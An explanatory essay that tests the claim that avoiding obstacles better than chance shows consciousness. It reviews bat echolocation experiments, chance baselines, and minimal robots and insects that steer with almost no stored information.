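# Obstacle avoidance as evidence of basic consciousness in animals and robots

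## What does the claim say?

The claim is that a creature that avoids obstacles more often than it would by chance must have at least a basic awareness of its own body and the surfaces around it, and therefore a basic kind of consciousness. Obstacle avoidance is the ability to use sensed information to change a movement so that the body does not strike something. Most animals that travel have some of this ability, and engineers have built it into cars, drones and household appliances. It is tempting as evidence because it is common and easy to measure, while scientists and philosophers disagree about which animals have experiences at all and have no agreed test.

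A bee flying low across a kitchen veers left to avoid a chair leg. A blindfolded person taps the leg with a stick and steps round it. A robot vacuum cleaner detects it with an infrared sensor and turns before touching it. Each changed course because of something it sensed, and would otherwise have hit the leg. Fogging the sensor or taking away the stick brings the collisions back. So all three had information, in some form, about where the leg was in relation to themselves, and an observer who recorded only their turns could not tell them apart. The person can also describe what the episode was like, including the jolt in the wrist and the small worry about the next step. People disagree about whether the bee feels anything, and most would say that the vacuum cleaner feels nothing.

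### Consciousness, awareness and "first-order"

A state is phenomenally conscious, or a subjective experience, if there is something it is like for the creature to be in it. The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and examples explain it better than definitions do. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, borrows several from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams are phenomenally conscious. The release of growth hormone is not, and neither is the nervous system's reaction to a masked image, which is followed so quickly by a second image that the viewer reports not seeing it. Muehlhauser adds that when he played basketball as a teenager, he would twist an ankle, keep playing, and feel a rush of pain about five seconds later, when the play ended. The pain is a clear example of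 phenomenal consciousness, but his nerves' response to the injury during those five seconds probably is not. He also distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from "sentience" in the thin sense of sensing and responding to one's surroundings, as a robot vacuum cleaner does.

Functional awareness is having information about the surroundings or the body available to guide action, whether or not anything is experienced. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) use a notion of this kind for artificial systems, namely the abilities to process, store and use information for goal-directed action. They chose it because it lets engineers compare machines without first deciding whether any machine feels anything. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, had already suggested keeping "consciousness" for experience and using "awareness" for the functional notion.

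A related idea is access consciousness, which Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, defined as availability for use in reasoning and in rationally guiding speech and action. This requires much more than steering. Meertens and colleagues see some overlap with their own notion of awareness, but say that access consciousness implies a subject to whom the information is available, while awareness in their sense does not. A swarm of firefighting drones could therefore have this awareness without there being any such subject.

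First-order awareness is awareness of the world or of one's own body, as opposed to awareness of one's own mental states. Seeing a chair leg is first-order awareness, whereas noticing that one is seeing it is awareness of a mental state. Knowing where one's limbs are is also first-order, though it can sound like a kind of self-awareness. Carruthers and Gennaro (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, treat pain and internal touch, which are senses directed at the body, in the same way as vision and hearing.

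Philosophers also use "first-order" in a different sense, for a family of theories of consciousness. On the first-order theories of Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, a state about the world can be phenomenally conscious even if the creature has no thought about that state, as long as finely detailed perceptual content is available to the processes that guide thought and action. On these theories, a state about the world can still be unconscious. One version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Robert Kirk, counts perceptions as conscious when they are available to belief and thought, and as unconscious when they are available only to guide movement. So even if a first-order theory is correct, showing that the bee has a state about the chair leg does not show that the bee experiences the leg.

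Higher-order theories are stricter, holding that a state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in it, through a thought or something like an inner sense. Their defenders start from cases where perception seems to work without being felt. In one of their favourite examples, from Carruthers's *Brute Experience* (1989), a driver lost in thoughts of next summer's holiday steers deftly round a double-parked lorry, then "comes to" with no idea what he has been seeing. Carruthers concluded that a creature's sensitivity to its surroundings is not enough to establish that it feels like anything to be that creature. He has since abandoned the theory of consciousness he built on such cases. The example is also weaker than it looks, because the driver may have seen the lorry consciously, without paying attention, and forgotten it at once. Kristin Andrews, a philosopher of animal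 minds, considers such driving merely inattentive, and Rosenthal, despite being a leading higher-order theorist, grants her the point in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*. He thinks laboratory evidence for unconscious perception is much better than evidence from driving.

### The argument in steps

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, so it is best read as a reconstruction of a tempting thought. It goes like this:

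1. The creature avoids obstacles above chance, meaning better than the same body would do if its movements were unrelated to where the obstacles are.
2. So it has information about where surfaces are and where its own body is.
3. So it is aware of those surfaces and of its body.
4. So it has first-order consciousness: there is something it is like, for the creature, to perceive the surface and to have its body where it is.

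One could dispute the inference from the score to the information, since a creature might manage with less information than step 2 attributes to it. The larger problem is that "aware" in step 3 can be read in two ways. Each step looks fine on one reading or the other, but neither reading supports the whole argument. If "aware" means functionally aware, step 3 merely restates step 2, and step 4 does not follow, because functional awareness by definition leaves open whether there is any experience. If "aware" means phenomenally conscious, step 4 follows, but step 3 is unsupported, because the argument gives no reason to infer that a creature with the information also has experience.

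Ordinary speech makes it easy to confuse perceiving something with having a conscious perception of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mouse that stays in its hole because it is conscious of the cat outside. Normally this means only that the mouse perceives the cat. If being conscious of the cat requires the perception itself to be conscious, then watching the mouse stay put does not establish that it is conscious of the cat, and we would need to know more about the perception. If it does not, the mouse can be conscious of the cat through a perception that is not conscious, which sounds contradictory but is not. Carruthers and Gennaro think it may be best to avoid the phrase "conscious of".

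Rosenthal and Weisberg, in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, trace a related mistake to confusing the consciousness of a creature with the consciousness of its mental states. A creature is conscious in the everyday sense when it is awake and responsive, but it does not follow that any of its perceptions are conscious. They raise the possibility that lizards and frogs are awake and responsive all day without ever being in a conscious mental state. This has not been shown, but the four steps do not rule it out. Block, in *Concepts of Consciousness*, regards this kind of confusion as a general hazard of the subject. People reason from some premises that are true of one kind of consciousness and others that are true of another, "and we end up with trouble". He compares them to Aristotle, who used a single word sometimes for average velocity and sometimes for velocity at an instant.

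The conclusion follows if we add the premise that anything with information about surfaces and its own body available to guide its movements also has some experience of them. But that premise is what is in dispute. Anyone who accepts it must either grant that the robot vacuum cleaner has some slight experience or explain why the machine's information is inadequate.

### A view close to the claim

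A blog post, SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness must be adaptive*, comes near to the argument. The blogger was responding to the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, whose signatories see at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in insects, and proposed to replace the yes-or-no question with four layers of function:

- automatic behaviour, such as reflexes, which every living thing has and robots have too
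- models of the body and the environment
- causal models, which bring in some reasoning and prediction and allow a creature to override its reactions in the light of what it has learned
- introspection, in which a system models its own processing

On this scheme, anything with distance senses, which the post lists as sight, hearing and smell, must have models of its body and surroundings. Insects clearly have the two lower layers, but the evidence that they have causal models is marginal. The blogger is also willing to speak of limited degrees of consciousness in many of the animals the declaration covers. Together, these claims look a lot like the four steps, with eyesight in place of successful steering. They move from a sense to a model of body and world, and then to a little consciousness.

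Touch is not on the blogger's list, however, so the blindfolded person's stick would not count. The blogger puts robots in the bottom layer and does not say whether any belong higher up, though an infrared sensor works at a distance and some robot vacuum cleaners store a map of the room. It is hard to deny that such a map is a model of the environment. Having a distance sense also may not imply having a model, since a sensor might drive a wheel directly without one.

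The more important difference is philosophical. The blogger, SelfAwarePatterns, is a functionalist who identifies consciousness with what a system does and thinks there is no strict fact about which functions deserve the name. On this view, the argument doesn't need a further step from functional awareness to consciousness. Someone who thinks experience is either present in a bee or absent from it would still need that step, and the scheme doesn't supply it. Even so, the blogger sees no reason why an insect would have evolved anything worth calling pain if it shows only reflexive withdrawal and avoidance, and never learns from an injury or responds to it flexibly.

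### How strong is the claim?

The claim that obstacle avoidance shows awareness may mean only that avoiding obstacles is functional awareness. That is close to true by definition, and both a bee and a robot vacuum cleaner would qualify. The claim still has some content, because definitions differ in what they require. Meertens and colleagues include storing and retrieving information, so a machine that responds to its current sensor reading and stores nothing might meet a looser definition but not theirs. They also treat awareness as varying in degree and along several dimensions, so the bee and the vacuum cleaner can be compared. But none of this establishes whether either of them experiences anything.

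A more ambitious claim is that avoidance is a marker of phenomenal consciousness, meaning that observing it raises the probability of consciousness without proving it. In the same way, a fever is evidence of flu, though many people with a fever have something else. Rosenthal thinks that behaviour cannot be a marker of consciousness. In his view, a state affects behaviour through its content (what it represents), and the same content can guide behaviour whether or not the state is conscious. Behaviour would then show that an animal has mental states, but not whether they are conscious.

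Part of this case is too quick, because a behaviour can still be a useful marker of consciousness if unconscious perception sometimes produces it, just as fever can be a useful sign of flu even though it has other causes. Rosenthal needs the stronger claim that unconscious states produce the behaviour about as readily as conscious ones do. He does argue for something like it, on the ground that being conscious adds little or nothing to a state's usefulness. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal sentience, disagrees and holds that conscious perception facilitates certain behaviour that comparable unconscious perception does not. Rosenthal replies that the unconscious states in experiments usually carry a weaker signal, which could explain the difference by itself. He may be right, but the question remains open until somebody compares conscious and unconscious states of equal strength.

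The strongest claim is that avoiding obstacles above chance is sufficient for phenomenal consciousness. The closest idea in the research literature is what psychologists call the objective measure. On this measure, a perceptual state is conscious if the subject detects the stimulus more accurately than chance, even if the subject denies perceiving anything. The subjective measure relies on people's reports instead. Defenders of the objective measure distrust reports, partly because a cautious person may deny a faint impression that a bolder person would report. Rosenthal replies that caution affects what people are aware of as well as what they say, and that a state one is wholly unaware of is not conscious on any common-sense understanding. His reply relies on the principle that conscious states are those one is aware of being in, which many first-order theorists reject. However, experimenters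 apply the objective measure to human volunteers, who are already assumed to have experiences, so extending it to bees is a large further step, and extending it to robot vacuum cleaners is a larger one.

If the claim is that avoiding obstacles is sufficient for consciousness, a single counterexample would refute it, but the kind needed depends on what is said to be conscious. The broad claim is that anything that avoids obstacles is conscious of something. Refuting it requires a thing that avoids obstacles and has no experience at all, and the robot vacuum cleaner is the obvious candidate. The narrower claim is that the particular state guiding the avoidance is itself conscious. Blindsight and left visual neglect are evidence against only the narrower claim, since people with these conditions are conscious. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and can respond accurately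 to things they deny seeing. *Avoidance of obstacles in the absence of visual awareness* (McIntosh, McClements and colleagues, 2004) reports that most patients with left visual neglect still took account of objects on both sides when reaching between them, despite a tendency to ignore the left one in another task.

The argument does not need the further claim that avoidance is *necessary* for consciousness. That claim would mean that anything unable to avoid obstacles has no experience, and a person who lies still and dreams is a counterexample. Similarly, if a bee keeps flying into a window pane, that does not show that it feels nothing.

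The claim that avoidance is a marker of consciousness would be wrong if things without experience avoided obstacles as reliably as things with it, but individual exceptions don't refute it. The claim might also hold for one group and fail for another. Avoidance could be evidence of experience in animals, if their steering evolved together with whatever experience they have, but not in robot vacuum cleaners, which engineers designed to avoid furniture.

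## What does a better-than-chance score show?

A bat that flies at a row of vertical wires without knowing where they are will sometimes pass through a gap by luck. How often this happens depends on the bat's width and the spacing of the wires. The first step of the argument, that a creature avoids obstacles above chance, therefore requires comparing how often the creature got through without touching anything with how often the same body would have got through on paths unrelated to the obstacles. Experimenters can count the first but have to estimate the second. Bats are a good case because biologists have flown them through rows of wires for more than a century, and some of them estimated how often bats would get through by luck alone.

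### Working out chance

Flieger and Schnitzler (1973), in *Ortungsleistungen der Fledermaus Rhinolophus ferrumequinum bei ein- und beidseitiger Ohrverstopfung*, flew greater horseshoe bats through nylon strings hung 15 cm apart. Suppose that a bat flies straight at the strings and measures 10 cm across with its wings drawn in. It will touch a string if its midline passes within 5 cm of one on either side. That rules out 10 of every 15 cm, so an unguided bat would touch a string on 67% of flights and pass cleanly on 33%. In general, for a body narrower than the gap:

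probability of a collision = width of body ÷ spacing of obstacles

Horseshoe bats can narrow themselves to 7.5 cm, which raises the share of flights expected to miss the strings by chance to 50%. Flieger and Schnitzler therefore gave chance as a range, from 33% to 50%. They assumed that the bats had learned how far away the strings were, folded their wings in time and approached the strings head-on. A bat that kept its wings spread or came in at a slant would hit the strings more often, so if the range is wrong, it is probably too high. An overestimate is the safer error because it understates how far the bats beat chance.

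In *The Sensitivity of Echolocation in Bats*, Grinnell and Griffin tested little brown bats with wires 30 cm apart and estimated the chance score at about 35%. By the same formula, that corresponds to a bat 19.5 cm wide. If little brown bats could squeeze down to 10 cm, chance would be 67%, and some scores that look skilful would be luck. But Grinnell and Griffin also quote a long series of flights by Curtis (1952), who used the same species and spacing with progressively thinner wires. His bats passed cleanly 85% of the time when the wires were 1.21 mm thick, 52% at 0.26 mm, 39% at 0.12 mm and 36% at 0.07 mm. The thinnest wires were presumably too fine for the bats to detect, and the score levelled off almost exactly at the estimated chance level.

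A raw score means little without an estimate of the score luck alone would produce. *Vision Impairs the Abilities of Bats to Avoid Colliding with Stationary Obstacles* reports that 26% of 2,248 approaches to an obstacle by bats ended in a collision, but whether that is good flying depends on how much of the bats' path the obstacle blocked. Scores from different layouts are hard to compare for the same reason. In *Echolocation behaviour of the big brown bat (Eptesicus fuscus)*, Sändig, Schnitzler and Denzinger (2014) made the task harder by moving the wires closer together, which lowers both the score a bat would get by luck and the score it gets by skill.

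### Taking away one sense at a time

A score above chance suggests that something is guiding the bat, and removing one sense at a time can identify what it is. In the 1790s the Italian physiologist Lazzaro Spallanzani blinded bats. Once they had recovered, they avoided obstacles as well as intact bats did, and some came back from a night's hunting with full bellies, according to the University of Bristol's *The Discovery of Biosonar*. His Swiss contemporary Charles Jurine found that bats avoided obstacles badly when their ears were plugged with wax. Spallanzani thought the wax might simply have distressed them. *The Discovery of Biosonar* describes how he put tiny brass tubes through the plugs and compared plugged bats that could hear with plugged bats that could not.

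The two men concluded that blinded bats avoid obstacles by hearing. *Early milestones in the understanding of echolocation in bats* (Grinnell, 2018) points out that they did not realise the bats were making the sounds themselves. Removing a sense can therefore show which sense an animal uses without showing where the information comes from.

In 1908 the American zoologist Hahn repeated many of these experiments with vertical wires, which let him measure the bats' skill. The bats could avoid the wires without sight but not without hearing. He also smeared their wings with vaseline to test whether they were navigating by touch, and the University of Bristol reports that they flew as skilfully as before.

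Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos, then graduate students at Harvard, had a microphone that picked up ultrasound, sound too high for people to hear. They hung steel wires a foot apart across a sound-proof room, as Kettering told radio listeners in *Catching Up With Nature*. According to a 1941 newspaper report, Papers Past's *Blind Flying*, the bats hit the wires on 36.5% of flights, and blindfolding them did not change this. So about 63.5% of flights were clean, compared with the 35% or so that Grinnell and Griffin later gave as chance at that spacing. The newspaper does not give the number of flights, so the gap is hard to test statistically. Plugging the bats' ears spoiled their avoidance, as did tying their mouths shut and sealing them with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. Grinnell writes that the sealed bats were completely disoriented until even a tiny crack appeared in the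 film. The bats needed both to make sounds and to hear them, because they were locating the wires by echo, an ability Griffin named echolocation.

Sight may affect how well bats avoid obstacles even if blindfolding them leaves their average hit rate unchanged. *Visual cues enhance obstacle avoidance* notes that in the 1941 tests, bats that seemed to steer by sight often did better with their eyes covered, perhaps because the room was too bright for them. If some bats improve when blindfolded and others get worse, the average may hardly change.

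Flieger and Schnitzler's experiment is the most informative of these, because they varied how much the bats could hear. They glued small plastic tubes into the ears of five bats and either left the tubes open or filled them. A light filling of foam weakened the echoes by 15–25 decibels, cutting their power by a factor of roughly 30 to 300. A tight filling weakened them by 55–60 decibels, a factor of roughly 300,000 to 1 million. The strings were taut enough to vibrate audibly at the slightest touch, and any touch counted as a failure.

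| Ears | Flights | Clean flights |
|---|---|---|
| Open tubes, before the plugging tests | 416 | 83.2% |
| One ear lightly plugged | 401 | 54.6% |
| Both ears lightly plugged | 504 | 76.6% |
| One ear tightly plugged | 411 | 35.5% |
| Both ears tightly plugged | 391 | 41.7% |
| Open tubes, after the plugging tests | 370 | 83.8% |
| *Chance (calculated)* | | *33–50%* |

With tight plugs, the bats did no better than chance, but Spallanzani's worry applies here too. These bats were reluctant to fly, often had to be forced into the air, and fumbled their landings, so they may have hit the strings because they were upset. The results with light plugs are much harder to explain this way, since a second plug should have added to the discomfort, yet bats with two did far better than bats with one. Flieger and Schnitzler propose that the bats work out a string's direction by comparing how loud its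 echo is in each ear. One plug distorts that comparison, while two similar plugs leave it nearly intact.

### How far above chance is far enough?

Some unguided bats will beat the expected score by luck, especially if they make only a few flights. As an invented example, suppose that 35% of unguided flights pass cleanly and that a bat passes cleanly on 30 of 50 flights. An unguided bat would average 50 × 0.35 = 17.5 clean flights. The standard deviation, which measures how far such a count typically strays from its average, is √(50 × 0.35 × 0.65), or about 3.4. The bat's score is 12.5 flights above the average, or about 3.7 standard deviations. An unguided bat would do at least that well about 3 times in 10,000.

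The answer depends heavily on the 35% chance rate. If unguided bats pass cleanly half the time, the expected number is 25 out of 50, and an unguided bat would reach 30 about one time in ten, so 30 clean flights would be only weak evidence that a bat was guided. In a real example, Flieger and Schnitzler's bats with one lightly plugged ear scored 54.6%, which is about nine standard deviations above chance if chance is 33%, but only 1.8 if chance is 50%.

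The calculation also treats every flight as an independent trial, but flights by the same bat are not independent, because a sharp or sluggish bat will be so on most of its flights. Grinnell and Griffin report that three bats passed cleanly through 0.18 mm wires on 32 of 46 flights, which is about 4.9 standard deviations above chance by the same calculation. But 46 flights by three bats are weaker evidence about bats in general than one flight by each of 46 bats would be.

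The score also depends on which flights the experimenters choose. Grinnell and Griffin filmed those three bats only when they were flying well and heading straight for the wires. That is reasonable for testing what a bat can do at its best, but it overstates their average performance. For a separate analysis of the bats' calls, they picked 146 of about 650 filmed flights because the bats had visibly reacted to the wires. They acknowledged that this gave them an unusually high proportion of flights in which the bats missed the wires. Comparing those 146 flights with chance would be circular, because they were chosen for the bats' reactions.

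### Good scores without sensing the obstacle

Even a high, accurately counted score can mislead if the creature gets through without sensing the obstacles at the time, for example by memorising a fixed layout. To guard against this, Flieger and Schnitzler shifted the strings sideways at random after nearly every flight. Grinnell and Griffin recorded the first flight through the room for fourteen of their bats. All fourteen called at a faster rate as they approached the wires, so familiarity could not explain the reaction. When the experimenters took the wires down but left up the hooks that had held them, the calls did not change in the same way, which suggests that the bats had not been responding to the hooks.

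A habit can also look like skill. A beetle that always veers left will miss every obstacle placed ahead of it and slightly to the right. Randomly placing the obstacle to the left or right exposes the habit, because the beetle will then veer into it about as often as away from it. Experimenters can also record the creature's paths in an empty room, lay them over a plan of the obstacles, and count how many would have ended in a collision. This gives a baseline that accounts for the creature's habits and size.

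A body's shape can matter as much as its senses. *A review on locomotion robophysics* (2016) describes work by Li and colleagues (2015) on discoid cockroaches, which have rounded bodies and push their way through dense, grass-like beams. The researchers built a small six-legged robot with a box-shaped body, and it failed to get through. When they fitted it with a thin rounded shell modelled on the cockroach, it rolled onto its side and slipped between the beams. They added no sensors and did not change how they controlled the robot, so the improvement came from the shell.

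Shape also makes a large difference to how well living insects get past obstacles. *Streamlined shape of cyborg cockroach promotes traversability in confined environments* (2024) tested cockroaches carrying a circuit board that let researchers steer them. When the board was mounted on top of the body, adding 4 mm (about a third of the insect's height), 18% of attempts to pass through a low gap succeeded. When the board was implanted, 90% of the cockroaches got through. This difference doesn't show that the second group perceived gaps better.

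Strictly speaking, neither experiment measured obstacle avoidance, because a robot that rolls between beams touches them all the way. An experimenter who counts arrivals on the far side instead of contacts could easily credit the robot with avoidance. But body shape can distort a count of contacts too, because a narrow body touches less than a wide one on the same path. The baseline therefore has to come from the same body, since a comparison between a slim robot and a bulky one would mostly measure their difference in width.

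### What the score is evidence of

Suppose the obstacles move unpredictably, the baseline comes from the same body, and the score falls to chance when the experimenter blocks one of the creature's senses without otherwise disturbing it. Then the creature's path depended, through that sense, on where the obstacles were. The best explanation is that information from the obstacles reached whatever controls the creature's movement. This supports part of the argument's second step, but it does not establish that the creature has a lasting record of where things are or any separate information about its own body.

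A score at chance shows less, because a creature can sense an obstacle and still hit it. Little brown bats call faster as they near an obstacle, unless they have been deafened. Grinnell and Griffin used this change to estimate when a bat had noticed the wires in its path, and found that bats reacted to wires 3 mm thick from about 2 metres away on average. In the few flights they examined that ended in a touch or a collision, the calls quickened in much the same way as in the clean flights, so those bats had apparently detected the wires. A score at chance may therefore mean that the creature sensed nothing, or that it could not turn sharply enough to use what it sensed.

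"Above chance" covers a wide range of skill. In *Modulation of acoustic navigation behaviour by spatial learning in the echolocating bat*, horseshoe bats flew an obstacle course twelve times without a single collision. They sped up on one version of the course as they learned it, but memory of the course cannot explain the first clean flight. A hypothetical animal at the other extreme passes cleanly on 800 of 2,000 flights when luck would give it 700. It hits something 60% of the time, and most people watching would call it clumsy. Yet its score is about 4.7 standard deviations above chance, further than the invented bat with 30 clean flights out of 50. On the objective measure, such a slight edge would count as conscious perception in a person. The claim about obstacle avoidance sets no minimum level of skill, so under that claim it must count as conscious perception in this animal too.

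## How little machinery does obstacle avoidance need?

To steer around obstacles, an animal or robot needs a sensor, something that moves its body, and a link between the two. Step 2 of the argument assumes that this link carries information about where surfaces are and where the body is. Robots are a good test of this assumption because their builders know exactly what the link contains. In the simplest robots that avoid obstacles, it contains much less than step 2 assumes.

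### Touch

In the late 1940s William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small three-wheeled robots called Elmer and Elsie, which he described as tortoises. He wanted to find out whether complicated behaviour could come from a few parts with many connections between them, rather than from many parts. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland uses Grey Walter's unpublished notes to explain how they worked. One motor drove the front wheel and another swivelled it continuously, so the tortoise wandered in loops. A light sensor always pointed the same way as the wheel. Two vacuum tubes amplified its signal and controlled two relays (electrical switches), which ran the motors. When the sensor picked up a moderate light, the swivelling stopped and the tortoise drove towards it.

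The shell hung on a rubber mount. If the tortoise bumped into something, the shell shifted and closed a switch. The switch fed the second tube's output back into the first, which turned the amplifier into an oscillator. According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), the relays then alternated about once a second between slow driving with fast turning and fast driving with slow turning. The tortoise butted, turned and backed away until its shell swung free. Lights had no effect on it during this time or for one more oscillation, a delay that Grey Walter called a brief memory of the obstacle.

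The switch closed in the same way whichever side the knock came from, and also when a steep slope tipped the shell. The tortoise therefore detected a problem and retained that signal for about a second, but had no information about where the obstacle was. It got free because a machine that keeps pushing and turning will usually end up facing a clear path.

The body strikes the obstacle first, so this is not obstacle avoidance as defined here. The tortoise was also unreliable. Holland found that in the only known film of Elmer and Elsie, one of them fails to respond to obstacles. Even so, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba's Ancestor* counts the pair among the ancestors of the robot vacuum cleaner.

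Touch can prevent collisions if the sensor reaches out ahead of the body, as the blindfolded person's stick does. Cockroaches use their antennae in this way. In *Deciding Which Way to Go*, Ritzmann, Harley and colleagues (2012) sent cockroaches down a corridor that ended in a T-junction. In 84% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance, the cockroach turned away from the side whose antenna touched the back wall first. To do this, a cockroach needs to register only which antenna touched first. This counts as obstacle avoidance if we treat the antennae as sensors and not as part of the body that must stay clear.

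Antennae also guide climbing. Cockroaches that met a block began to rear up before any leg had touched it, and they reared higher for taller blocks. When Ritzmann and colleagues shortened the antennae, the cockroaches started climbing later. Without antennae, they used something like the tortoise's method, either lifting their front legs higher each time they hit the block or pushing forward until their heads went over the top.

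An insect can use the length of its antennae in place of a measurement. *Zoborg*, a paper on remote-controlled beetles, notes that insects tend to climb a barrier if their antennae reach above it and to walk along it if they do not. An insect that follows this rule responds differently to obstacles of different heights without needing to store a figure for the obstacle's height or its own.

Cockroaches running at high speed may not avoid obstacles. In *Transition by head-on collision*, American cockroaches ran head first into a vertical wall at up to 1.5 metres per second and were running up it within 75 milliseconds. The paper suggests that crashing may be useful because an insect that can survive it doesn't need to slow down first.

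### Two sensors and two wheels

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary vehicles in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One of the simplest has a sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Suppose that each sensor gives a higher reading the closer an obstacle is on its side. With uncrossed wiring, each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side:

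left wheel speed = cruising speed + *k* × left sensor reading

right wheel speed = cruising speed + *k* × right sensor reading

Here *k* is a fixed number that sets how strongly the vehicle reacts. Suppose the cruising speed is 10 cm per second, the wheels are 20 cm apart, and an obstacle on the left raises the left wheel's speed to 14 cm per second. The left wheel then travels 4 cm farther than the right wheel each second, so the vehicle turns right at 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. Once the obstacle is out of the left sensor's range, both wheels return to the same speed and the vehicle goes straight.

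If the wires cross, so that each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side, the vehicle turns towards the obstacle and hits it at increasing speed. Braitenberg observed that someone watching would be inclined to call the first vehicle afraid and the second aggressive, though they differ only in which wheel each sensor drives.

Crossed wires can also produce avoidance if each sensor slows the opposite wheel. An obstacle on the left then slows the right wheel, and the vehicle turns right while losing speed. This design is better when an obstacle is straight ahead and affects both sensors equally, because the vehicle slows down and might stop in time instead of accelerating into the obstacle, as the vehicle with uncrossed wires would.

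Either design can keep a vehicle from touching most obstacles, so both fit the definition. Neither stores anything, and the only calculation is one multiplication and one addition or subtraction for each wheel. The vehicle has information about which side the obstacle is on. It has no information about where its own left side is, and needs none, because the builder attached the left sensor to that side.

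### Echoes as pushes

In the 1980s most designers of mobile robots had the machine build a model of its surroundings, plan a route through it, and then move. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried connecting sensing to movement much more directly. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes his robot Allen, which was about 17 inches across and had a ring of twelve sonars, which measure the distance to a surface by timing the echo of a sound pulse.

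Allen's control program treated every echo as a push away from the place it came from, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance:

push = 1 ÷ distance²

Suppose one obstacle is 1 metre ahead and another is 0.5 metres to the left. The first gives a backward push of 1 ÷ 1² = 1, and the second gives a push to the right of 1 ÷ 0.5² = 4. Together they make a push of about 4.1 (the square root of 4² + 1²), pointing right and about 14 degrees backward. Allen would turn on the spot to face that way and roll forward. The program ignored any total push that was too small to matter. A separate reflex stopped the robot whenever something was directly in front of it.

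The readings formed a simple map, with the robot at the centre and a distance in each direction. This is more than Braitenberg's vehicles have, but still very little. The map showed where the latest echoes had come from without grouping them into objects, so three echoes from one wall counted as three separate pushes on the robot. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks defends storing so little by arguing that the world is its own best model, because it is always up to date and a robot can sense it again.

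Allen avoided obstacles in the full sense of the definition. It wandered round a laboratory and a machine room for several hours without hitting any fixed or moving obstacle. Brooks gives no baseline, but a robot driving blindly through a cluttered room for hours would surely have hit something. He admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. Two people could also herd Allen through doorways and between rows of disk drives by walking towards it.

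Adding up pushes can leave a robot stuck, a well-known weakness of the method. When Allen had a goal, its program added a pull toward it. If a sonar error led Allen to choose a goal on the far side of a wall, the goal's pull and the wall's push could nearly cancel, leaving the robot stationary. To deal with this, Brooks added a module that detected when the robot had been idle for a few seconds and searched for a new place to go.

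Allen's program ran on a separate computer, but avoiding obstacles did not require one. Brooks's group next fitted two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, with three infrared sensors at the front and one at the back. Each sensor registered only whether something was within a set distance, so each car could distinguish at most 16 situations from its four yes-or-no readings. The control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, each performing one elementary operation such as "and" or "or". Flynn and Brooks (1987) conclude in *MIT Mobile Robots* that the better engineers understand a task, the smaller they can make the machinery for it.

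Tom and Jerry could also follow moving objects without running into them. One part of the program drove the car towards anything that moved, and another stopped it when something was too close. The cars had no rule about keeping a suitable distance, although an observer might suppose they did.

### Steering by image motion

Sonar measures distance directly, whereas a single eye does not. Flying insects can still avoid surfaces by using the way the image moves across their eyes. For a surface directly to one side, the speed of the image is:

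image speed = flying speed ÷ distance to the surface

A bee could therefore keep to the middle of a passage by moving away from the side where the image moves faster. Suppose a bee is flying at 1 metre per second along a tunnel 50 cm wide, 20 cm from the left wall and 30 cm from the right. The image on the left moves at 5 radians per second and the one on the right at about 3.3. The bee moves right until it reaches the middle, where both images move at 4 radians per second.

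Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues tested this by training bees to fly along a tunnel with movable patterned walls. When both walls were still, the bees flew down the middle. They flew closer to a wall that moved in the direction of flight, which slowed its image, and further from one that moved the opposite way. Bees measuring distance directly would have had no reason to leave the middle, so these bees seem to have been balancing image speeds. In the invented example, the bee would fly about 4 cm right of centre if the right-hand wall moved with it at 0.3 metres per second.

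The method needs no stored distances or map, but the bee's visual system must work out how fast the image is moving from the changing light in its eyes, which is harder than reading a switch. The method fits the definition of obstacle avoidance because the bee adjusts its path before it touches either wall. It works only while the bee is moving past surfaces with a visible pattern, and it helps little with an obstacle straight ahead, whose image expands instead of sliding past.

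For that case there is another shortcut. Anything the bee is approaching looks larger and larger, and the time left before contact is roughly:

time to contact = angular size ÷ rate at which angular size is growing

Angular size is the angle that an object takes up in the field of view. An object of width *w* at distance *d* has an angular size of about *w* ÷ *d*. If the bee approaches at speed *v*, that angle grows at a rate of about *w* × *v* ÷ *d*². Dividing the angle by its growth rate cancels out the width and leaves *d* ÷ *v*, which is the time the bee will take to reach the object at that speed. For example, if the image takes up 0.1 radians and is growing at 0.05 radians per second, the bee will arrive in about 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2 seconds.

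That image could come from a chair leg 5 cm wide, half a metre away, approached at 25 cm per second. It could also come from a tree trunk 50 cm wide, 5 metres away, approached at 2.5 metres per second. The bee could not use these measurements alone to tell the two apart, but it would not need to, because in both cases it has 2 seconds to turn. So a creature can know when it will hit something without knowing how big the thing is, how far away it is, or how fast either of them is moving.

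The lecture slides *attractor dynamics approach* describe a robot that also uses time to contact to avoid obstacles. Obstacles repel the robot's heading and targets attract it, much as with Allen. When two obstacles are close together, the robot's stable headings lead around them, but as the gap widens, a new stable heading appears between them. The robot then goes through the gap, although no separate part of its program checks whether the gap is wide enough.

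### Avoidance without a nervous system

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell, visible to the naked eye, that creeps across the forest floor in search of food. It has no neurons. It leaves a trail of slime as it moves, and *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* suggests that the trail may help it avoid places it has already explored.

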